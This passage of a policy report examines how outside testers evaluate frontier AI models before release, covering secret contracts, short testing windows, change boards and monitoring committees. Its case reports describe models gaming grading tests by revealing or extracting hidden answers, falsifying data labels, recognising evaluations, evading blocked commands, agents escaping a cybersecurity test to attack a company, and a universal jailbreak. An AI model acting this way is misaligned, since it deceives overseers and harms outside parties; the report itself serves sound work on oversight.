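Some parties may fill gaps in the public rules through their contracts, which would make those gaps matter less. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information typically use "bespoke contracts with terms rarely visible to the public". Developers can also substantially influence the timing and scope of these assessments and whether the findings are made public. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that test models for developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are well placed to know but also have an interest in better terms. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI likewise did not provide for public transparency about testing.

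A contract might therefore contain an excellent change procedure or none at all, and an outsider reading the results can't tell which. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on companies to help evaluators be open about their access and the broader terms of an evaluation. The need for such an appeal suggests that this openness isn't yet normal.

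There are good reasons to keep parts of these agreements secret. A detailed entry in the change log of a hacking test could help an attacker or reveal tasks that the institute wants to reuse. Canada's AI safety institute, in an article that UK AISI summarises, recommends stating a test's aim and method openly while withholding sensitive material such as hacking datasets. By that standard, the rules for making changes can be public, because knowing that a developer has two days to answer a request and that its silence counts as approval would not help anyone break into a network.

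Publishing the terms wouldn't remove every form of pressure. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to influence current evaluations. He also thinks its check on conflicts of interest misses pending job offers, and gives the deliberately absurd example of an evaluator whose sister's company offers him a lucrative post while he is testing its model. The worry about access is realistic, and an institute that fears losing access may not use its contractual right to repair tasks.

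### The rules compared

The first three rows of the table concern a company's own documents. The rest concern tests of individual models, or arrangements that might affect them.

| Rule and what it covers | Who may make a change | Who must hear of it, and by when | What reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: company framework | The developer | The public, within 30 days of a material change | A published justification |
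| Code of Practice: company framework | The developer, through approvers it chooses | The AI Office, within 5 business days of confirmation | A changelog giving how and why |
| Code of Practice: Model Report | The developer | The AI Office, within 5 business days of a confirmed update | A changelog giving how and why |
| Code of Practice: external tests | No rule | The AI Office gets methods and results, normally by release; no deadline for reporting a change | Key decisions, on request |
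| Executive Order 14409: classified benchmark | Government agencies, with no set procedure | No rule | No rule |
| US voluntary framework of August 2026 | Unpublished as of September 10, 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| CAISI agreements of May 2026 | Terms not announced | Terms not announced | Terms not announced |
| White House accord: deadlines set in December 2026 | No rule on tests | No rule on tests | No rule on tests |
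| SecureBio's principles, applying AEF-1 | The evaluator | Readers of its public report; no deadline | Methods and settings disclosed; errata for mistakes |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: guide to automated tests | The evaluator adjusts; no approver named | No named recipient or deadline | What changed, why and with what effect |

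## Case reports: how long evaluators get and what they did when plans failed

Contracts between developers and testers are mostly secret, so the best evidence of how plans change is what the two sides publish afterwards. Developers issue a system card with each major model, which describes the model's abilities and risks and often summarises the outside testing. Some testers also publish their own accounts. These documents show how long some testers had and what they did when a test went wrong. It is much harder to find out who approved a change or whether approval was required.

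### How long testers have had

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects what developers and testers disclosed about testing time up to April 2026. The historical rows below rest on the documents quoted there: OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, METR's report on GPT-5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, and the card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6. The two recent rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, and Apollo Research is a company that tests models for deception and sabotage.

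| Period | Model and release | Tester | Time for testing | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | METR had an earlier checkpoint |
| Historical | GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Access began four weeks before release |
| Historical | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | CAISI had a one-week window |
| Historical | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | CAISI had a one-week window |
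| Historical | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio tested two checkpoints |
| Second half of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | High-volume access on two of the days |
| Second half of 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days, from access to final report | New safeguard settings arrived on day 12 |

None of these testers had the 20 business days that the EU's Code gives as an example. SecureBio's 19 days included 15 business days, about the same as METR's three weeks with GPT-5. A three-day window leaves almost no time to deliberate, because a review that stopped work for a day and a half would use up half the window.

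The rows mix different testers, subjects and kinds of access, so they don't show a trend. A tester whose questions are already written needs less time than one who has to build new experiments for each model. The durations aren't strictly comparable either. miclchen warns that a tester who gets access seven days before a launch may not have seven days to test. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). For o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of April 2025, the system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, which match only if OpenAI was counting working days.

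The table also leaves out every test whose length nobody published. METR's otherwise detailed account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, gives no access dates. METR also lists a report on Claude Opus 5.5 dated September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. METR evidently had findings by then, but the date doesn't show when it started testing. The unreported windows may be shorter than the reported ones, because a company has more reason to publicize a long window than a short one. This is only a guess, though, since Anthropic did disclose that AISI had three working days.

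### The gap between releases

A tester who runs out of time might ask for more, but the next model may already be ready for testing. The table below gives the time between some of two companies' main releases.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (historical) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 73 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, September 22, 2026 | 60 days |
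| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | 69 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 26, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | 69 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | 75 days |

July 24 is the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and June 26 is the date of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The release date of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the research group Epoch AI. Fable is Anthropic's most capable line for general use. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Mythos is a related line with looser safeguards, available only to approved partners.

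Testers may get only a single week because developers finish the version they want tested shortly before they want to sell it. That is a likelier reason than the pace of one company's releases alone, since two months between flagships is long enough for a 20-business-day test of each.

The pace is a bigger problem for an institute that tests for several companies. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart, so four-week windows ending on their release dates would have overlapped for 20 days. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart. If a plan fails in the last week of one test, the staff who could repair it may already be working on another. The parties should agree at the start which tests the institute will drop first.

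### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. It had a standard rule for handling cheating but still ended up with no figure it trusted. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

The time horizon compares a model with people. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on it, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

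chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so a horizon of 11 hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. The model may finish them much faster.

GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method is to mark such attempts as failures, but it also worked out what would happen if it treated them differently.

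| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. Long tasks affect the estimate most because a strong model starts to fail on them. Once METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of these tasks, and the top of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes instead put the estimate far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

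METR published all three estimates and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate, which counted every cheating attempt as a failure. That rule was already METR's standard method, so nobody could have accused it of choosing the figure after seeing the results. But the rule can make a model look weaker than it is, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

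Reporting every reading was probably the right decision, because it kept METR and OpenAI from quietly picking the one they preferred. But METR's rule covered only how to score each cheating attempt, not how many attempts would make the whole measurement useless. A plan could cover both, for example by requiring the tester to withhold a headline figure if reasonable ways of scoring cheating put the model on different sides of the threshold.

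METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so it could in principle also have rewritten the instructions and rerun the tasks. That would have taken time, and the new score might not have been comparable with those of earlier models.

Instead, METR relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

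Both kinds of evidence are weaker than a successful test. The developer supplied the benchmark scores, and a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it, as two models had recently done in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. In METR's defence, the threshold was very high, and rough evidence can be enough to show that a model is far below it. The same evidence would be little use in the invented hacking test if the model had solved 4 networks and the threshold was 5.

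METR alone decided how to treat the cheating, but OpenAI had some power over what the public could read about it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood their review to be a check for confidential material and reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

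### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo therefore had at most 12 days to test it before release, and miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its actual testing window was shorter.

Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided to give no formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card. It released the model based on other tests, from which it judged the model well aligned, with a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour.

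A tester can withdraw without a change board's agreement unless its contract forbids it. Withdrawing keeps a hurried test from being taken as reassurance. But it puts little pressure on a developer whose release date doesn't depend on the findings, and it leaves the public without an outside assessment of what the tester had doubts about. Anthropic's disclosure matters because if the card had left Apollo out, readers wouldn't have known that anyone had attempted an outside assessment.

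Seven months later, Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, and this time it reported results with a caveat. Apollo put the model in six simulated scenarios that might tempt it to deceive or sabotage. In one of them, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. According to OpenAI, Apollo believed that because of this and the short window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

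Reporting the numbers with a warning is probably more useful than declining to report them, since readers can weigh them for themselves. But people may repeat the numbers without the warning. A fall from 36% to 0.17% looks like an enormous improvement, and a company could quote it in good faith.

AISI also ran short of time with GPT-6 Astra, so it narrowed its claim. It had wanted to know whether overseers could catch the model misbehaving by reading its reasoning or watching its actions. It finished four simpler tests, which measured abilities such as how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning, but could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. AISI therefore reported abilities that could help the model evade monitoring and made no claim about whether it does so.

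AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a later test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers deliberately planted no route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The result can be scored as 11 out of 11 or 11 out of 12. The difference hardly matters with a score this high, but near a threshold an interrupted run could decide the result, so a plan should state whether the tester repeats it, drops it or counts it as a failure.

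### When the model or its safeguards change during a test

Testers often have to work with more than one version of a model. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days, an average of four days each if it tested them one at a time.

SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best-documented recent case of a change partway through an evaluation, in this case to the safeguards. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and tested several variants built on the same checkpoint. One benchmark measures whether a model will help someone get round the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI had switched off the separate biological classifiers in one variant, leaving the model's own refusal training as the only safeguard. That variant refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous pre-release checkpoints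 had refused all of them.

SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. With the classifiers still off, an updated variant refused every request, as the variants with full production safeguards had done throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

The process worked in this case. The early report gave the developer a week to respond and the tester another week to check the response. Since the checkpoint stayed the same, SecureBio's knowledge scores were likely to remain valid, and the refusal tests most needed repeating.

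The improvement from 2.1% to 100% is still weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI knew which behaviour had failed and could have fixed only that. A plan could make the check fairer by reserving some of SecureBio's private holdout tasks for testing a fix.

AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and, after six hours of work, found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round safeguards that works across many requests. It succeeded on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to The Decoder.

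OpenAI says its own testing confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this leaves the public with only the company's word. The objection is fair about the safeguards, but it doesn't affect what AISI had learned about the model's hacking ability. SecureBio received the new configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra 11 days before the model's release, which was enough time to retest and write up the results. A plan could protect time for retesting by requiring the developer to finalise its safeguards a week before release, or else to delay the release until the institute has retested them.

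METR has a good way to record such changes, although it developed the method for documents. In early 2026 it reviewed the February 11 version of an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic then sent a revised version on March 3. METR (2026) published a review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. It did the same in May for part of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. In both cases METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version as well, and promised a further review if those changes materially affected its opinions.

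An institute could treat a new checkpoint the same way by keeping the old results, publishing the new ones beside them and explaining the differences. This takes more work for a model than for a document because a tester has to rerun the tasks, but it prevents a late switch from erasing an unwelcome result.

Developers already keep public logs of changes to their system cards. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the earlier test. The log entry includes the date and the reason but not the old scores. On the same day, OpenAI added results from updated versions of several alignment tests. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 7.3% of runs, compared with 5% in the original test. Without the note about the updated test, a reader might think the model had got worse. Anthropic used the changelog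 of its Claude Opus 4.5 card to correct a statement about which puzzles it had trained the model on.

These logs cover corrections to a published document. Every entry in the GPT-6 Astra log was made after the release, and none concerns a change to an outside test while it was running. Case reports can show that a problem occurs and that some response is feasible within a few days, but not how often plans change, how often one side refuses a request, or how many changes nobody disclosed.

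### Changes that neither party chose

Governments can also change a testing plan. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without giving AISI early access, although it gave this to similar American organisations. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

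Later that month the cause appeared to be political. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it by saying that these are American companies, and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, American testers must have finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI began, or officials made an exception for it. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions by publication.

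Critics disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who called the Mythos decision a "worrying precedent" and argued that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. On that view, leaving AISI out makes the testing worse, whatever the diplomatic reasons. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. That would take the choice away from developers, but it would not settle which of two governments tests first. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that a different approach might earn the country earlier access.

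AISI continued to work with OpenAI's models after the dispute. By December 1, it had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's hacking safeguards disabled, which suggests that OpenAI was still cooperating.

No change board could have refused the White House's request, because neither the developer nor AISI made it. If American testers go first, for up to 30 days, and the release date stays fixed, AISI gets whatever time is left. A plan could at least start the testing window on the day AISI receives the model, and list which tests to drop if the model arrives late. The change log should then record who caused the delay, because otherwise a thin or late report would look like AISI's failure.

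Sometimes evaluators don't even have time to make a request. In July 2026, AI agents left an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and attacked an outside company. That is reason enough to let whoever is running a test stop it at once and explain afterwards. OpenAI now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's internal work with tools and alerts staff who can halt it. It also paused work that didn't meet its new safety requirements until the work complied.

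Restarting a test is different, because the conditions have usually changed by then, and a restart under new conditions should require a change request. For example, ExploitGym, a public hacking benchmark, now has a version that keeps the test environment offline and stops models from installing software packages during a run. Those restrictions make escape and cheating harder, but they may also make some tasks harder, so scores from the new version might not be comparable with older ones.

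## Change boards: engineering practice and survey evidence

Published accounts of AI tests seldom reveal who approved a change. Aerospace and defence programmes decide who will review changes before work begins by setting up a configuration control board, a group of named specialists who review every significant change to a product's design. IT departments run a similar body, the change advisory board, but it has a worse reputation, partly because a survey linked outside approval with slower and less reliable software teams.

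### How an engineering board works

Suppose a contractor that builds radars for the US military wants to redesign one of the radars' circuit cards. The work starts from a baseline, the approved description of the product at a given moment. NASA's *Configuration Management*, a chapter of a handbook for systems engineers, describes four baselines, which cover what the whole system must do, what each component must do, the detailed design, and the version that is ready to fly.

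The contractor then writes an engineering change proposal, the equivalent of a change request. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Engineering Change Proposals Utilizing DD Form 1692* (2018) require the contractor to describe the change and the need for it, list the items and documents it affects, and state how approval or refusal would affect the delivery schedule.

The Department of Defense's 2001 handbook, *MIL-HDBK-61A*, describes the later steps in most detail. (Its 2020 replacement, *MIL-HDBK-61 Revision B*, is guidance rather than a requirement.) The contractor analyses how the new card would affect cost, schedule, safety, training and connected equipment. Before the board meets, its secretariat sends the proposal to everyone affected and collects their technical agreement and commitments on cost and time.

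Who has to approve a change depends on whether it is classified as major or minor. If the contractor controls the card's design documents and the card still meets the government's requirements, the contractor can go ahead alone. But if the new card needs different test equipment that the government is responsible for, the change is major and goes to the government's board. For a minor change, a government representative typically checks only that the contractor was right to call it minor. A major change mislabeled as minor could cause serious problems in use.

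The programme manager normally chairs the board and makes the decision. The other members, from fields such as engineering, logistics and contracting, give advice and record their agreement or disagreement, but they don't vote. The chair can approve the proposal, with or without modifications, or refuse it. NASA also wants a chair with authority over the project's changes, and members who can commit the teams they represent.

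After approving a change, the board issues a written directive and a contracting officer amends the contract. The approval also specifies which units the change applies to (its "effectivity"), such as only new radars or also those already delivered. Engineers then verify that the product matches its updated documents. NASA keeps the change requests, the decisions, the reasons for them and the audit results.

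NASA distinguishes a change from a waiver, which releases a project from a requirement but leaves the baseline unchanged. AI testers could use the same distinction. If a server crash destroys two of the ten attempts on one network, a waiver would let the institute report eight attempts there, while the evaluation plan would still require ten everywhere else.

### How quickly engineering boards decide

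The defence documents sort proposals by urgency and give example times for the first two priorities.

| Priority | Typical reasons | 2001 handbook | 2018 form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Danger to life, a threat to national security, or a system in live use that has stopped working | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Urgent | A possible hazard, or a delay to an approved schedule | 30 days | 30 days |
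| Routine | Everything else | No figure; the contractor proposes a date | No figure |

The handbook's times cover only the technical decision, and the contract amendment comes afterwards. The department tells each programme to set its own target times, and the Department of Defense guide to planning change proposals gives some of its example lead times in months.

Most of this timetable is too slow for an AI test. An "urgent" decision could arrive two days after a four-week testing window closed, and even the 48-hour emergency decision would take two of the three days that Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. A broken test network wouldn't normally count as an emergency under the defence criteria, since it endangers nobody and isn't a system in live use. The parties would need their own categories, with decision times set in hours.

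An institute could still copy the department's procedure for emergency changes, which lets the contractor send a short message first and a full proposal within 30 days. The institute's staff could send a three-line request in the morning, get a decision that afternoon and add the full reasons to the change log by the next day. The request would have to name the fault and the proposed repair, because otherwise staff could adjust their reasons after seeing the new score.

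### The version used in information technology

A change advisory board reviews proposed changes to live computer systems, often at a weekly meeting. Many organisations also have an emergency board of a few members who can confer within hours when a system is down.

According to O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)*, a chapter of a book on IT change management, a large organisation may make dozens or even hundreds of changes a day, too many for weekly meetings to handle. IT departments therefore approve some changes in advance. Joe the IT Guy's *Time for DevOps Change*, a practitioner's blog post, describes "standard changes" as low-risk, tried and tested work that needs no further approval. The blogger wants to keep jobs such as activating a network port away from the board. For other familiar changes, staff can follow agreed steps and get approval without going to the board.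 Regulators also authorise some changes in advance, under stricter conditions.

Unlike a large IT department, a testing institute may need only eight changes in four weeks, which a weekly board could easily handle. But a request that arrives at a random time would wait three and a half days on average for the next meeting, and a three-day test would more likely than not fall entirely between meetings. Reducing the number of requests wouldn't shorten the wait, so the board has to meet on demand.

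### What the DORA survey found

The best-known evidence against change boards comes from DORA, a research programme on software teams that is now part of Google Cloud. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers. About half were in North America, and 38% worked in the technology industry. DORA had gathered over 31,000 responses in six years, but it created its two measures of change approval for the 2019 survey, so the figures below come only from that year's sample.

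Respondents reported how often their organisation released code, how long finished code took to reach users, how long it took to recover from a failure, and what share of its changes caused a failure. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by their answers. Elite performers made up 20%, high performers 23%, medium 44% and low 12%. Low performers typically took between one and six months to get finished code to users, and 46 to 60% of their changes caused a failure. In the other groups, the typical failure rate was 0 to 15%.

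DORA found that people whose organisations required approval from an outside body or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures, although reducing failures is the main reason for having a board. The researchers explain that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier, and they report that the data supported this. People who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

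"2.6 times" may make the association sound larger than it is. If the figure compares proportions, at most about 31% of the people with formal approval were low performers (2.6 × 12%). The chapter on change approval gives no confidence interval. The link between change approval and performance was significant at the usual 5% level, whereas most links in DORA's model were significant at 0.1%.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, reported that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery and had no correlation with the failure rate, according to a passage in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*. However, the 2019 report describes earlier research as finding a negative correlation between heavy approval and failure rates, which, taken literally, would mean that boards reduce failures.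 This is probably a mistake, because the same page then cites the earlier research as evidence that they don't.

### Why the survey can't show that boards cause failures

DORA asked people about their approval process and their performance at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first. The researchers observe that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. That could produce the whole association between approvals and poor performance, even if boards did no harm.

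A survey could also fail to show a benefit if teams with fragile systems are the ones that use boards. Suppose 30% of these teams' changes would fail without a board, and 15% fail with one. Teams with sturdier systems have no board, and 15% of their changes fail. The survey would show no difference in failure rates between teams with and without boards, although the boards had halved the failures of the teams that used them.

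Company size is another possible explanation. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and suggested that heavy procedures and tightly connected systems both contributed. Being large and having old, entangled software may lead a company both to set up a change board and to release slowly. The researchers tested for the effects of size and industry on performance, but they don't state whether the 2.6 figure adjusts for them.

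Part of the association is true by definition. DORA measures delivery time from when a programmer commits code to when it runs for users, so a three-week wait for a board adds three weeks to that time. The delay is a real drawback, but it does not show whether the board made better decisions.

The sample also has limits. DORA recruited through mailing lists, social media and people's own contacts, and acknowledges that this probably reached mainly organisations already familiar with DevOps, a movement that brings together the people who write and run software. Many DevOps followers dislike change boards. In an interview, *Change management in a fast paced DevOps world*, a practitioner named Sanker recalls that the audience at a 2018 conference laughed and cheered when Nicole Forsgren, who led DORA's research, said the change advisory board "is useless". Respondents with that view might blame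 a board for problems that had other causes.

Later evidence does little to settle the matter. IT Revolution's *DevOps and CAB* (2023), a conference talk, describes how the restaurant chain Wendy's worked with Google Cloud, identified its change advisory board as the main constraint on software delivery, and greatly streamlined approval. The speakers report faster and better releases. Unlike the 2019 survey, the talk offers a before-and-after comparison, but it covers one company in the middle of a wider overhaul, and Google Cloud had an interest in the result. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* describes large banks that have invested in DevOps for a decade and still send releases to advisory boards. Banks also have to satisfy regulators, so their continued use of boards isn't evidence that boards work. DORA's own guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still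 relies on the 2019 results.

For AI testing, the biggest limitation of DORA's survey is that it measured visible failures, such as a software change that takes down a website. A biased change to an evaluation plan can make a dangerous model look safe without causing any visible failure, and the institute may even finish early. On DORA's measures, a board that prevented such changes would appear only to cause delay. The survey is therefore a good reason to worry about waiting times, but a poor guide to whether a joint board would make test results more trustworthy.

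### Seats, votes and deputies on a joint board

An engineering board can make decisions without voting because its chair has authority over the programme. No one has that authority over both a developer and a testing institute, so neither can act as chair and decide for both.

The Department of Defense's interface control working groups are a closer parallel. They bring together technical staff from, for example, two contractors whose products must fit together but who have no contract with each other. The contractors first sign an agreement, because even well-meant technical arrangements "can break down in the face of fiscal pressure". The group then drafts a shared document that both sides approve, and the government arbitrates what they can't resolve. A developer facing a launch date is under similar pressure but has no arbitrator unless the evaluation plan names one.

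The department also insists that only one organisation has authority over a document at a time. Under that rule, the developer would control the model, the institute would control its harness and the text of its tasks, and the joint board would control the evaluation plan. The institute could speed up its logging software without asking anyone, but would need the board's approval to give the model extra tools, because that would change the test conditions in the plan.

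Four members, two from each side, would probably be enough, plus a non-voting secretary to keep the change log. Each side should have one vote, so that neither gains by sending more people, and approval would need both votes. On each side, one member should be able to understand a technical fault, and one should be able to commit resources, such as two days of an engineer's time, without asking a superior, so that the board can decide the same day.

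Under the 2001 handbook, members are expected to attend every meeting, which is too strict for a short test. If each of four people is free at short notice 90% of the time, and their absences are unrelated, all four will be free only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Naming one equally available deputy for each seat raises this to 96%. If the quorum is one person from each side, the board can meet 98% of the time even without deputies. The actual figures would be lower because absences cluster around weekends, holidays and launches, so it makes sense to have both deputies and the smaller quorum. The department requires the board's charter to name its deputies. A joint board should do the same, so that neither side can pick a deputy to suit a particular request.

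The two sides have one vote each, so they will sometimes tie. When they disagree about scoring, the institute can often report the result both ways, and the board needs a tie-breaker only if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A choice between two checkpoints is harder, because there may be time to test only one. The plan should name an outsider to settle such ties within half a day and state which tests continue in the meantime. It should also set a default outcome in case one side never votes.

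### When members have seen the results

Engineering change boards want their members to know as much as possible, and the Department of Defense encourages contractors to attach test data to a change proposal. A board that controls an evaluation plan needs members who have not seen the results, because its decisions can change the model's score.

The secretary could remove scores from each request before passing it on, and ask members to declare what they have seen. A member who has read the transcripts could explain the fault, answer questions and leave before the vote. A deputy who has not seen the results would then vote in that member's place, and the log would record who had seen what.

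This is hard to combine with NASA's requirement that members can commit their teams. People with that authority tend to be senior, and senior people are likely to hear how an important test is going. The two sides could give more junior members written authority up to a limit, such as three engineer-days or a two-day delay, and keep those members away from the results. Small institutes may not have enough staff for this. Since nobody can verify what the developer's members know from their company's own tests, a joint board is a weak safeguard for any change that mainly affects the score. Such changes need a decision from someone outside both organisations, or a rule written before testing.

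### What to send to the board

DORA would still keep change boards for coordinating teams and for decisions that trade speed against risk. In an AI test, those decisions include switching to a new checkpoint, moving the release date, choosing which tests to drop when time runs short, and restarting after a security incident. In each case the developer and the institute both have to give something up, and neither has all the relevant information. If the developer offers a new checkpoint on day 14, its staff know what has changed in the model, and the institute's staff know how many days a rerun would take. An hour's meeting should produce a better decision than either side would make alone. The board should also decide the change's effectivity, in this case whether the institute repeats the first two weeks of runs on the new checkpoint or reports them separately.

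A board is a poor way to handle small technical faults. DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its consequences. It recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch mistakes. Someone other than the person who wrote the change still approves it. In the hacking test, a second engineer at the institute could approve the repair of a broken network and record it in the change log, where the developer could see it and object.

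The automated test could be a script that follows a known solution through each network. It would probably have caught the misconfigured task that the AI Security Institute found was impossible. It should run on all 20 networks, because staff who look for faults only where the model failed will find only faults that could raise the score when fixed. Peer review alone wouldn't correct that bias, since both engineers work for the institute and may share its suspicions about the model.

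Sorting requests this way saves time. In the earlier example, eight changes caused six days of delay because half of them waited a day and a half each for review. If only two go to the board and it answers each within a day, the delay falls to two days at most, plus about an hour for each peer review. Quick decisions also keep staff from saving up several repairs for one meeting, which would make it hard to tell which repair had changed the score.

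Even a fast board can't help if not enough time is left to make the change. If repairing and rerunning three networks takes four days, an approval on day 26 is too late for findings due on day 28. The parties should agree on a last day for each kind of change. After that date, the institute would describe the fault in its findings and leave the test as it is.

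## Independent monitors: evidence from clinical trials and AI assessments

Medical research offers a precedent for handling the score-related changes that a joint board can't safely decide. Since the early 1960s, some clinical trials have had a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts who review the results as they accumulate and advise whether the trial should continue, change or stop.

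### How a data monitoring committee works

A trial's sponsor, the company or agency responsible for it, usually appoints the committee and pays its members. Under the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), members may take payment for their committee work but should have no other continuing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. The FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in July 2026, so it had not yet replaced the agency's 2006 guidance.

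Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005), in *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, studied data monitoring committees for Britain's National Health Service. Their project, DAMOCLES, combined literature reviews, surveys of trials, interviews with experienced members and case studies of four committees. They concluded that sponsors should cover members' costs but keep any other reward too small to affect decisions. Committees commonly had three to eight members, with general agreement that they should include a statistician and a clinician.

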